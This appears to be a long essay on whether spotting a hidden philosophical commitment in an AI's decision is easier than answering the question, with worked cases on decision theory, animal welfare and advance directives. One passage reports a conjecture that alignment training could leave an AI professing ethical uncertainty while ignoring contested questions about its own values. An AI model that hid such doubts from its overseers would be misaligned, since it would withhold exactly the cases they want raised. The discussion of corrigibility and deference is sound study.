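# Whether recognizing a philosophical question is easier than answering it

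## The claim and the argument about AI deference behind it

Suppose a health agency ranks treatments by the years of life each adds for a given cost, and it can afford only one of two. The first would save a 25-year-old, who would live another 50 years. The second would save five people in their seventies, who would each live another eight years, for a total of 40. The agency funds the first. This takes a side in a dispute among moral philosophers over whether saving a life matters more when more years of it remain. The agency's staff may never have discussed that question, because they only chose a formula. Their choice contains a hidden commitment, which is a position on a disputed question that someone takes by making a choice, without stating the position.

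Noticing a hidden philosophical commitment seems easier than correctly answering the question behind it. An outsider could point out the agency's assumption in a minute, while philosophers have argued over it for decades. Whether this holds in general matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI systems now make many decisions on people's behalf, and some researchers doubt that these systems will be good at philosophy. One proposal is that they notice philosophical questions and hand them to people. That helps only if a system that answers such questions badly can still notice them reliably.

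### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) set out the underlying worry in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. Dai's premises are that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find those questions hard to answer. So even an AI without technical faults could help bring about a bad future if it or its users acted on mistaken philosophical views.

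Dai had at first thought of only three ways for AI to go right in this respect, and other people later suggested two more. The full list in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is:

- People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, which means that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They program that understanding into the AI, and it solves the problems on its own.
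- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to solve the problems.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before humans settle space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.
- Developers make AI systems corrigible, so that the systems accept correction from their users and help them to stay in control. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and their share of the universe until they have solved the problems. Enough users have to care, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime.

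Dai thought it would be hard to complete any of these routes without something going wrong, given competition between developers, the difficulty of coordinating, and the unreliability of human values in new situations. The fairly modest conclusion is that the target people have to hit with AI is smaller than it would otherwise appear.

One commenter, Shmi, called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list contained only what people had come up with so far, and that repeated failure to find an easy plan is some evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter, William_S, suggested that settling philosophical questions well enough for a fairly good future might be easy, even if settling them well enough for the best possible future is very hard. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. If William_S is right, an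 AI needs to notice only the questions where a mistake would do great damage.

### Leaving the hard questions to people

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about the corrigibility route. In the comments Dai received, Shah wrote that it might "just work": researchers would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and enough of the people overseeing the systems would care about the philosophical questions to get them solved. Shah was very uncertain about this and thought it was a question more about humans than about AI.

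Dai objected that an AI might corrupt the values of the people it serves, by accident or because someone wants it to, and those people would then be poor judges of the questions it brought them. Dai also thought competition would probably lead companies to sell systems that obey the end user, so ordinary users would have to be careful about philosophy too. Finally, in a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI might need to ask people about many things, and some of the questions could themselves distort the values of whoever had to answer.

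Shah answered that people would face most of these difficulties without AI, and that a corrigible AI could help with them. For example, it could hold back risky queries until people had a theory of how values become corrupted. By the end of the exchange, the two had traced their disagreement to whether such an AI could help much with hard philosophy. Dai expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah was no longer sure of that and thought the gap might even shrink, but called the intuitions behind this view fragile.

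A similar disagreement came up in October 2025 in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025), an essay about a different subject. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had moved to AI safety full-time, did not think philosophical difficulty made alignment much harder. Thornley thought developers should aim for corrigible assistants that have no philosophical views of their own to act on, and probably would. People could then use the assistants to work on philosophical questions. Thornley imagines asking one a question and getting back a map of the possible views, with the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Philosophers have made slow progress partly because each spends a lifetime on one small part of that map.

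In the January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without catastrophe, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether some remark was dishonest. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the AI company, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In Carlsmith's view, a mistake is an existential danger only if it leads people more or less permanently down the wrong path. A well-behaved AI that is unsure about a philosophical issue could also in many cases "just ask us", although Carlsmith describes other cases, such as judging what counts as manipulation, in which asking may not help.

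In all three versions of the reply, someone has already noticed the question. Shah's overseers know which questions they care about, Thornley's user types one in, and Carlsmith's AI is unsure, which it could hardly be about a question it had missed. The health agency has not noticed its question. Suppose it gives its budget to a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views. The assistant still has to fund one treatment or the other, and it takes a side on the question whichever it funds. If it applies the agency's formula with full confidence, it has no reason to ask anyone. The reply therefore also needs the premise that the system can tell which decisions to refer to humans.

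The argument also needs people to handle the decisions well once they receive them. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a later post in the same line of thought as Dai's, argues that a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from humans who are wrong about very important matters. The post also raises a worry about recognition. Doubt about the nature of values can make an AI less certain that it should serve human wishes, so training for alignment might suppress such doubt. One possible result is a system that professes uncertainty about ethics in general but avoids applying it to its own values. Such a system would miss contested questions about its own values, where its developers most wanted it to raise them. The post offers this as a conjecture, without experiments.

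### Recognition, verification and answering

Recognizing a philosophical question, answering it and referring the case are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Recognition is noticing that a decision depends on a disputed philosophical question, without settling the question. A decision depends on a question when rival answers favour different options. The health agency's choice depends on one because counting years favours the 25-year-old, while counting lives favours the five older patients. If each of the five stood to gain 12 years, for a total of 60, both methods would favour them, and the agency could leave the dispute alone. Recognition therefore involves some reasoning about what each view implies and a judgement of materiality, which means whether the question matters enough in this decision to be worth raising. Referral, which means passing the case to someone else, comes after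 recognition.

Answering a philosophical question means reaching a justified view on it. A coin toss might produce the correct view but would not justify it. Thornley estimates that for each of the large questions in ethics or decision theory (the theory of rational choice), a newcomer has to read and think hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. A serious attempt at an answer is likely to fill a book. Even then, according to Thornley, most philosophers have only a best guess, or confidence about some small point, such as a fatal objection to one variant of one view.

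Verification is checking an answer that someone else has proposed. Like recognition, it sounds easier than answering, but a person who verifies already has a question and a proposed answer. Recognition starts with only a decision, which nobody has said contains a question. Thornley holds that checking answers in philosophy is not much quicker than producing them, though others dispute this. Even if Thornley is right, recognition could be easy, because someone can see that the agency's formula takes a side without being able to judge any argument for that side.

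### What makes a question philosophical and contested

In *What Is a Philosophical Question?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) sorts questions by what it takes to answer them. Some need observations, such as who is coming to the party on Saturday. Others need logic or mathematics, such as whether there are enough chairs if the guests bring their spouses. A third kind, which Floridi calls open, leaves room in principle for "informed, rational, and honest disagreement" even after all the observations and calculations are in. An example is whether to hold the party at all.

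Floridi also tests whether a question is open by asking if it remains reasonable to repeat it once the facts are known. If Alice asks how many people are coming and is told eight, it would be unreasonable for her to ask again. But if she asks why they are having a party on Saturday, she can reasonably say "yes, but why?" however many facts she is given. The test separates open questions from ordinary uncertainty. Experts disagree about whether a financial crisis will come next year only because they lack information, and in a year they will know.

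An obvious objection is that this lets in far too much, since which shoes to wear to a party is also an open question. Floridi accepts that such questions are philosophical, but only in the uninteresting sense in which 2 + 2 is a mathematical problem. The questions that deserve attention are those Bertrand Russell called "ultimate", by which Floridi understands questions whose answers affect the answers to many others. If nearly every choice involves some open question, a system could flag everything and always be right, but nobody would learn anything from its flags. The difficult part of recognition is therefore picking out the questions that are material.

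Being open in principle is also different from being contested. A question is contested if informed people still disagree about it after hearing each other's arguments, which a survey could reveal. Whether there will be a financial crisis next year may be contested without being open, and a question may be open in a community where everyone happens to give the same answer. The questions in the debate over AI deference are both open and contested.

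Thornley suggests that the disagreement lasts because one philosopher may raise a consideration that another had not thought of, or because the two may have such different basic intuitions that neither can argue the other out of them. In population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, and in decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication, and philosophers disagree about which implication to accept. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the central questions of ethics in *On What Matters* but persuaded few colleagues.

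### Four senses of "easier"

The claim is that, in a set of decisions where only some depend on a contested philosophical question, it is easier to pick out those decisions and name the question than to reach a justified answer to it. "Easier" can mean at least four things, and evidence that the claim is true in one sense need not support it in the others.

The most natural reading is that recognizing a philosophical question takes less knowledge than answering it. To flag the agency's formula, someone has to know that people disagree about years and lives, and to see which side the formula favours. That is much less than Thornley's ten papers and a book. But the difference in knowledge is smaller than it looks, because someone who watches for hidden commitments doesn't know which dispute will come up next and needs some acquaintance with all of them, while someone answering a question can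 study that one dispute.

On another reading, the claim is that recognition takes less computation than answering, meaning fewer steps of reasoning or less time and memory. Floridi borrows from computer science the idea of classifying problems by the resources they consume, but dismisses the hope of measuring the computational complexity of philosophical problems as an outdated dream. One can at least measure how long an AI system reasons before it replies. But a system has to attempt recognition on every decision it makes and attempt an answer only on those it flags, so recognition could take less computation each time and still take more in total.

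"Easier" may also mean that a person or system of a given skill level makes fewer errors. Researchers can measure recognition by the hit rate, which is the share of real cases that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. Answering a contested question has no such measure, because there is no answer key that all sides accept. Researchers therefore can't directly compare how often a model misses an ethical issue with how often it is wrong about the issue.

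Finally, judges may agree more about whether a question is present than about its answer. Informed people disagree about the answer to a contested question by definition, so the informative part is how much they agree that the question is present. Even high agreement would not show that they are right. For example, people who have never doubted that eating meat is acceptable will agree that a dinner menu raises no moral question.

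The deference reply depends most on the error rates. Recognition could be far easier than answering and still be too hard for the system in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and that ten of them depend on a contested question. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it refers nine of the ten to its overseers, along with about 500 decisions that raise no such question. Fewer than one referral in fifty would be a real case, and the tenth contested decision would go through unreviewed.

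## Three worked cases of spotting a hidden commitment

A system can miss a contested decision for several reasons, because recognition takes five steps. The health agency's choice between one patient of 25 and five patients in their seventies shows what each step involves:

1. Noticing a cue, which is a feature of the case that hints at a philosophical question. Here, the patients differ greatly in age.
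2. Naming the question, which is whether saving a life matters more when more years of it remain.
3. Seeing that rival views recommend different acts. What a view would recommend if it were true is its conditional answer. Here, counting years and counting lives favour different patients.
4. Knowing that the dispute is live, meaning that informed people still hold the rival views.
5. Judging materiality. Lives depend on the agency's choice, so the question is worth raising.

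If a system gets each of five steps right in 95% of the cases that reach it, it will flag only about 77% of the real cases (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). None of the steps requires deciding which view is correct, although judging materiality can sometimes depend on that.

### Two scheduling agents that run the same model

Two companies each use an AI agent to book time at a shared testing laboratory. The agents can't communicate, but both run the same model. Each can request only the slots its company needs, or over-request to be safe. If both request only what they need, each company gets a benefit of 3. If both over-request, the schedule clogs up and each company gets 1. If only one over-requests, its company gets 4 and the other gets 0.

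Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Let p be the chance that the other agent shows restraint. Neither agent can influence the other, so p is the same whatever this agent does. The expected value of restraint is 3p, and that of over-requesting is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1. Over-requesting is therefore better by 1, whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things are likely to go, given that the agent performs it. Since both agents run the same model, this agent's choice is evidence about what the other will choose. Let q be the chance that the two choices match. Restraint has an expected value of 3q, and over-requesting has an expected value of 1q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Restraint is therefore better when q is greater than 2/3. At q = 0.9, restraint is worth 2.7 and over-requesting 1.3. At q = 0.5, the values are 1.5 and 2.5, so both theories favour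 over-requesting and the agent can ignore the dispute.

The cue in this case is that the same model is on the other side. An agent that knows only that the laboratory has other customers doesn't have that cue. The question is whether a choice should be judged by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. Philosophers usually discuss this through Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The closed box holds the million only if the predictor expected the player to take just that box. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with the million.

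A scheduler can implement one side of this dispute without any mention of decision theory. If it forecasts how often other customers over-request, treats the forecast as fixed and picks the best response, it follows causal decision theory, even though its designers may only have wanted a good forecast.

A high match rate in past records is not enough to show that the theories disagree. Suppose each agent shows restraint on 95% of days, independently of the other. Their choices will match on about 90% of days by coincidence, but neither choice is evidence about the other. The evidential theory depends on how much an agent's choice changes the probability that the other shows restraint. If that probability is a when this agent shows restraint and b when it over-requests, restraint is better when 3a is greater than 3b + 1, so a has to exceed b by more than 1/3. Here a and b are both 95%, so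 an agent that looked only at the match rate would wrongly conclude that the theories disagree.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the slots are for. Over-requesting meeting rooms does little harm, but over-requesting hospital scans could delay someone's diagnosis. It also depends on who decides. A developer who sets one rule for every copy of the model causes both choices, so on either theory the developer compares 3 with 1 and picks restraint. Referring the case to the developer could therefore remove the dispute, while referring it to one of the clients would not.

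Answering would mean choosing between the theories. A defender of the causal theory can point out that over-requesting gives the client 1 more whatever the other agent has done. A defender of the evidential theory can reply that two agents who reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. But if a gene caused both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, the evidential theory would seem to advise against smoking, although giving it up would protect nobody. Some philosophers reject both theories. An agent can do all the arithmetic above without entering this argument.

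### A caterer's agent that replaces beef with chicken

A university caterer tells its purchasing agent to cut the emissions from its menus, and the agent replaces beef with chicken. This cuts the carbon footprint of a meal by around 80%, according to Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024). It also requires many more animals. An average chicken yields about 1.7 kg of meat and a cow about 360 kg, so a tonne of meat takes about 588 chickens or 2.8 cows.

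Buyers do overlook the number of animals involved, which a carbon total leaves out. Bryant (2026) notes in *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* that more governments and universities are committing to climate-friendly food purchasing, and that looking only at carbon can make the switch from beef to chicken seem like an obvious win. The number of animals is the cue to ask how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a cow's.

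Suppose for now that animals raised for meat have bad lives. Let w be the moral weight of a chicken relative to a cow, so that w = 0.5 means that a chicken counts half as much. Replacing a tonne of beef with chicken adds 588w units of harm and removes 2.8. Total harm to animals rises if w is greater than 2.8/588, or about 0.005.

This treats each life as one unit, although cattle live much longer than chickens. Reducing Suffering's *How Much Direct Suffering Is Caused by Various Animal Foods* gives lifespans of 42 days for a chicken raised for meat and 395 days for beef cattle. A tonne of chicken then involves about 24,700 days of life and a tonne of beef about 1,100, which raises the break-even weight to 0.044. The same page gives different meat yields, 1.9 kg for a chicken and 212 kg of boneless beef for a cow, which raise the break-even weight further.

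| What is counted | Meat yields from | Chicken units for each cow unit | Break-even weight of a chicken (cow = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Our World in Data | 212 | 0.005 |
| Lives | Reducing Suffering | 112 | 0.009 |
| Days of life | Our World in Data | 23 | 0.044 |
| Days of life | Reducing Suffering | 12 | 0.084 |

The agent can compare these numbers with published estimates. *Welfare Range Estimates*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the estimated gap between the best and worst states an animal can experience as a fraction of the same gap for a human. Its median for chickens is 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th percentile of 0.869. It gives no figure for cows, but Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities, uses pigs as a stand-in for cows in a spreadsheet that ranks groups of animals by priority. If cows have the pig median of 0.515,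 the break-even weights counted in days become 0.023 and 0.043 on the human scale, well inside the range for chickens. Counted in lives, with the yields from Our World in Data, the break-even point is 0.0024, only just inside that range.

On this account, recognizing the question is easy. The agent only needs to see that some credible weights for a chicken lie above the break-even point and others below it. To answer the question, it would need to know at least which side of that point the actual weight falls on.

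However, the comparison varies the chicken's weight but holds the cow's fixed. Many reasons for giving chickens a low weight, such as doubt about whether animals feel much at all, also apply to cows. Dividing the chicken figures by the matching pig figures gives 0.40 at the 5th percentile, 0.64 at the median and 0.84 at the 95th. This method is rough, but all three results are far above every break-even weight in the table. Rethink Priorities also puts 70% credence in the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied being within a factor of two of each other, assuming the animals are sentient and only pleasure and pain matter to welfare. On these figures, the switch increases harm to animals under each of the views, so the disagreement about the decision comes from something other than the relative weight of chickens and cows.

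The remaining dispute is whether that harm outweighs the lower emissions. Scott Alexander's *Moral Costs Of Chicken Vs. Beef*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the tradeoff. Moving from an all-chicken to an all-beef diet adds 2.2 tons of carbon dioxide a year, which would cost about $22 to offset. It spares the equivalent of 60 chickens, even if one cow counts for as much as 20 chickens. At about 30 days of life per chicken, beef is the better choice for anyone who would pay roughly a cent to prevent a day of a chicken's suffering. Someone who gives animals no weight should choose chicken. An agent that had named the question as "chickens or cows?" would have flagged the right decision but identified the wrong question, and its overseers might have spent their time on a comparison that wouldn't change the answer.

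The assumption that farm animals have bad lives also matters. Spirituality & Health's *Why It's Better to Eat a Cow Than a Hen or a Sow* (2017) reports ratings by the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, in which a score below zero means the animal would be better off dead. Norwood gives beef cattle 6 and chickens raised for meat −1. If he is right, the switch replaces good lives with bad ones, which is worse for animals at any positive weight. But suppose chickens' lives were slightly worth living, with a rating of +1, and that the ratings apply to each day of life. A tonne of beef would then produce about 6,600 units of good life and a tonne of chicken about 24,700w. The switch would increase the total if w were greater than 0.27, so a high weight for chickens would count in its favour. That follows only if it is good to create more animals whose lives are worth living, which is contested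 in population ethics.

An agent could also take on a commitment from its data. The *Animal Product Impact Scales* that Bryant updated report "days of suffering" for each food. On the tool's methods page, Faunalytics states openly that its researchers counted each day of life as one day, whatever its quality, because they thought subjective adjustments would introduce worse biases. An agent that copied only the totals into a purchasing formula would adopt this choice without anyone at the university having seen it.

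The question clearly matters here, because the caterer uses about 5,900 chickens instead of 28 cows for every ten tonnes of beef it replaces. Answering it would require deciding how much weight to give chickens, how to compare their suffering with climate damage, how good or bad the animals' lives are, and whether creating good lives has value.

### A health agent that applies an advance directive

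A 60-year-old woman with early signs of dementia signs an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. In it, she refuses antibiotics and other life-prolonging treatment from the time she stops recognizing her family. At 72 she no longer recognizes them, but she enjoys music and the garden and seems content. She then develops pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. An AI agent that manages her care plan finds the directive, confirms that she was competent when she signed it and cancels her prescription for antibiotics.

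Acting on the document assumes that the woman's earlier wishes have authority over her present care, even though checking it looks like administration. The cue is how much she has changed since she signed. An agent that looked only for a valid signature and the right diagnosis would miss this cue, although her records contain everything needed to spot it.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in living a life one believes to be good. Someone who thinks that years of dementia would spoil the life they have tried to lead has a critical interest in avoiding them. Dworkin argued that this interest survives when the person can no longer remember it, and that respecting their autonomy means following their earlier decision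 even if they are now happy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that people who sign directives often know little about what life with dementia will be like, and can't revise their choice once they find out. Many people also don't plan their lives as a coherent whole in the way Dworkin supposes. Dresser wanted carers to give more weight to the patient's current interests, which in this case favours antibiotics.

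Dresser's challenge also draws on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological connection through memories, intentions, beliefs and character, which comes in degrees. If very few of these connections link the woman of 60 to the patient of 72, the directive begins to look like one person's instructions for treating another. Parfit's account does not by itself determine how weak the links must be before the directive loses its authority.

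Naming the question is the hard step here, because the case contains two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the patient is the same person who signed, in the sense that matters. The other is whether a person's earlier values should override their present interests. If she is not the same person, there is a strong case for treating her. If she is, Dworkin's view still favours withholding antibiotics and Dresser's still favours giving them. A system that filed the case under "personal identity" and stopped after concluding that the patient was the same human being would have missed the second question.

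The facts can also remove the disagreement. If the patient were in severe pain that antibiotics would only prolong, her present interests and her directive would both favour withholding them. The law may narrow the choice too. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid refusal of treatment binding, but a refusal is not valid if the person has since acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it. Someone still has to judge whether contentment counts as acting that way. A patient's life may depend on that judgment, so the question is material.

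Answering the two questions would take a theory of what makes someone the same person over time, or an argument that the theory doesn't matter here, as well as a way to rank critical interests against present ones. Recognizing that there are two questions takes much less, but it still requires some familiarity with the debate.

### Why a range of views can be enough

The caterer's case suggests a general argument that recognizing a philosophical question is easier than answering it. Suppose a decision changes at some threshold, such as a particular weight given to chickens. Answering the question requires finding out which side of the threshold the true value is on. But someone can tell whether the decision depends on a contested question without knowing the true value, by checking whether informed people hold views on both sides of the threshold.

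The argument works best when the threshold lies well inside the range, because a rough estimate of the range is then enough. Near an edge, recognition needs precision too. The break-even weight of 0.0024 counts as inside a range that begins at 0.002, but a small change in either number could put it outside. Finding the threshold may also take a lot of work, since a system may have to work out what each view implies.

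In many cases, a system can also look up the range. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 1,785 English-speaking philosophers gave their views on 100 questions. The table shows the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view on three questions relevant to the cases. On Newcomb's problem and personal identity, the remaining respondents mostly gave other kinds of reply, such as "undecided".

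| Question | Views |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%; take one box 31% |
| What personal identity consists in | Psychological view 44%; biological view 19%; further-fact view 15% |
| Which groups have some conscious members | Adult humans 95%; cats 89%; fish 65%; flies 35%; worms 24%; plants 7% |

On the psychological view, a person survives through continuing memories, beliefs and character. On the biological view, a person survives as long as the same living organism does. A further-fact view holds that identity involves something beyond these, such as a soul.

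A system can tell from these figures that philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two, even if it doesn't know which is right. It would also do better to check the published results than to guess how philosophers divide. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers's article on an earlier survey, reports that when philosophers predicted how their colleagues would answer, many of the predictions were far off. Even specialists may therefore have a poor sense of how their own profession divides.

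The figures help more in some cases than in others. They are close to what the system needs for the scheduling agents, since causal decision theory standardly recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory standardly recommends taking one. They help less with the patient with dementia. Someone who holds the biological view will say that she is the same person, but can still side with either Dworkin or Dresser. Someone who holds the psychological view may think that a long chain of gradual changes still connects her to the woman who signed. For the caterer, the survey shows much more agreement that cats are conscious than that fish are, but Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about chickens, and knowing that an animal is conscious doesn't tell us how much moral weight it has.

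The survey only indirectly supports the idea that philosophers agree on which questions are open and disagree only on the answers, though this is plausible for famous problems. Bourget and Chalmers asked what respondents believed about each question, and someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may think the matter was settled decades ago. The question is still contested in the sense relevant here, which is that informed people continue to disagree about it. But the survey supplied the questions, so although it supports the claim that it is easy to know whether a dispute is live, it doesn't show whether philosophers, or anyone else, would notice that a laboratory schedule or a lunch menu raises a philosophical question.

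### Who sets the range of live views

Looking up the range moves some of the difficulty to whoever compiled it, since someone has to choose the questions. According to the discussion document *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), its list of questions took shape over many rounds of suggestions and feedback from philosophers. The list is a good guide to what the profession argues about, but it contains nothing on advance directives. A system that treated it as complete would miss the case of the patient with dementia and any dispute that arose after 2020.

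Recognizing a philosophical question has an advantage over answering it by majority vote because recognition depends less on the choice of respondents. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a discussion on LessWrong, lists 17 groups of respondents in which taking one box was at least as common as taking both. For example, 112 supporters of virtue ethics would take one box and 100 would take both, and among communitarians in political philosophy the numbers were 84 and 67. Changing the group can therefore reverse the majority. But both views have substantial support in each of these two groups, so a system would flag the question if it consulted either group.

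The choice of whom to ask makes more difference for the moral weight of chickens. In Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, researchers asked 526 people, recruited online in the United States, how many animals of various species equal one adult human in moral value. Many said one, and many others said no number would be enough. With the refusals to name a number included, the median was 1,000 for chickens and 50 for cows, which makes a chicken worth about 0.05 of a cow. Without them, the medians were 50 and 6, a ratio of 0.12. The researchers warn against relying on the medians because the answers varied so much. Still, the break-even weight of 0.084 falls between these two ratios, while the like-for-like figures from *Welfare Range Estimates* were all 0.40 or above. Whether the weight of chickens relative to cows is an open question for the caterer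 thus depends partly on whether ordinary people's opinions count.

Published expert ranges also contain philosophical choices. The chicken estimates assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Only a small minority of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accept this view. The estimates also assume that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. The researchers reply that rejecting hedonism should lower their animal estimates by about two-thirds and not much more, and that the alternative to equal treatment is very hard to defend. They may be right, but judging a view too hard to defend is already part of answering the philosophical question.

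The range is also narrower than the full uncertainty. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document behind the estimates, cautions that they reflect uncertainty given the chosen method, but not uncertainty about the method itself. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, thinks many people in the effective altruism movement are too confident in them. Another critique, *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, objects that the estimates were heavily influenced by two early decisions, to assume hedonism and to set aside neuron counts. After those decisions, the team's median for each species came close to the share of behavioural traits the species shows, multiplied by its probability of being sentient.

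A large disagreement, such as the one over neuron counts, may not affect a particular decision. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*. Weighting by neurons alone would give a chicken about 0.003 of a human's weight, roughly a hundredth of the median estimate. That could reverse a choice between spending money on chickens and spending it on people. But cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, by Alexander's figure, so the same method gives a chicken about 0.17 of a cow's weight, which is still above every break-even weight in the caterer's table. A system can therefore leave a dispute about the range unresolved if it has checked that the competing ranges fall on the same side of the threshold.

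Finally, someone has to decide how much support a view needs to count as live. In the PhilPapers survey, 7% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious, and 2% said the same of fundamental particles. Replacing beef with beans could therefore raise a contested question about the beans if the cut-off is 5%, but not if it is 10%. A low cut-off produces more false alarms, and a high one can exclude a minority that turns out to be right. A developer could choose a cut-off without having any view about plants, so choosing one is much easier than answering the question. But the developer would still have to decide whose disagreement counts, which the survey results can't settle.

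## Checking an answer compared with finding one

The comparison people most often make in support of the claim comes from computer science, where checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. Suppose a host is deciding which of four friends to invite: Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee. Let A stand for "Ann comes", B for "Bob comes", and so on. The host has six rules:

- A or B or C
- A or not B or D
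- not A or B or D
- not A or not B or not C
- not B or C or not D
- B or not C or not D

Finding a guest list that meets all six rules is a small case of 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, each rule joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether at least one assignment of true and false values satisfies every rule.

Anyone can check a proposed list in one pass. If only Ann and Dee come, Ann's presence satisfies the first two rules and Dee's satisfies the third. Bob's absence satisfies the fourth and fifth, and Cal's satisfies the sixth. Someone without a proposal could try all 16 possible lists, of which four work. In general, n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and the simplest algorithm inspects all of them, as the textbook section *Satisfiability* explains. With 100 variables and 400 rules, checking one assignment means reading at most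 1,200 entries. A full blind search means trying about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion a second.

Finding a solution is easier than it would be by blind search, because there are much better methods. In August 2026 the best proven running time for n variables was about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 variables that is roughly 400 billion steps, ignoring smaller factors.

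3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. In the host's case, the question is whether an acceptable guest list exists, and the list itself is the proof. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a quick algorithm for it would give quick algorithms for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but the question is still open as of December 2026.

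### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Until recently, many computer scientists assumed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

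The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving out constants, the new running time is 2 raised to the power n log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0, it is less than cn once the formula is large enough. 3-SAT therefore doesn't need exponential time.

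Finding a solution is still much slower than checking one, as far as anyone knows. The new exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, and even an exponent of √n would be too large for a quick algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are consistent with it.

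The refutation also makes no difference to any formula that a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the more favourable version of OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

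Two conjectures about how long it takes to find an answer were disproved in October 2026, which weakens one reason for believing that finding is hard. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for thinking that P and NP differ. Many people have tried and failed to solve problems like 3-SAT quickly, and a quick algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling. Only the first supported the two disproved conjectures, which concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and to find all the shortest paths in a network. People's failure to find a faster method therefore now looks like weaker evidence that there isn't one.

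None of this tells us much about philosophy, because it concerns how fast a computer can find solutions that are easy to check. Even a proof that P equals NP would help only with questions of that kind. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a computer could then, in theory, efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. But there is no formal proof that all sides would accept of whether saving a life matters more when the person has more years left to live.

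### Checking as a way to supervise and train AI

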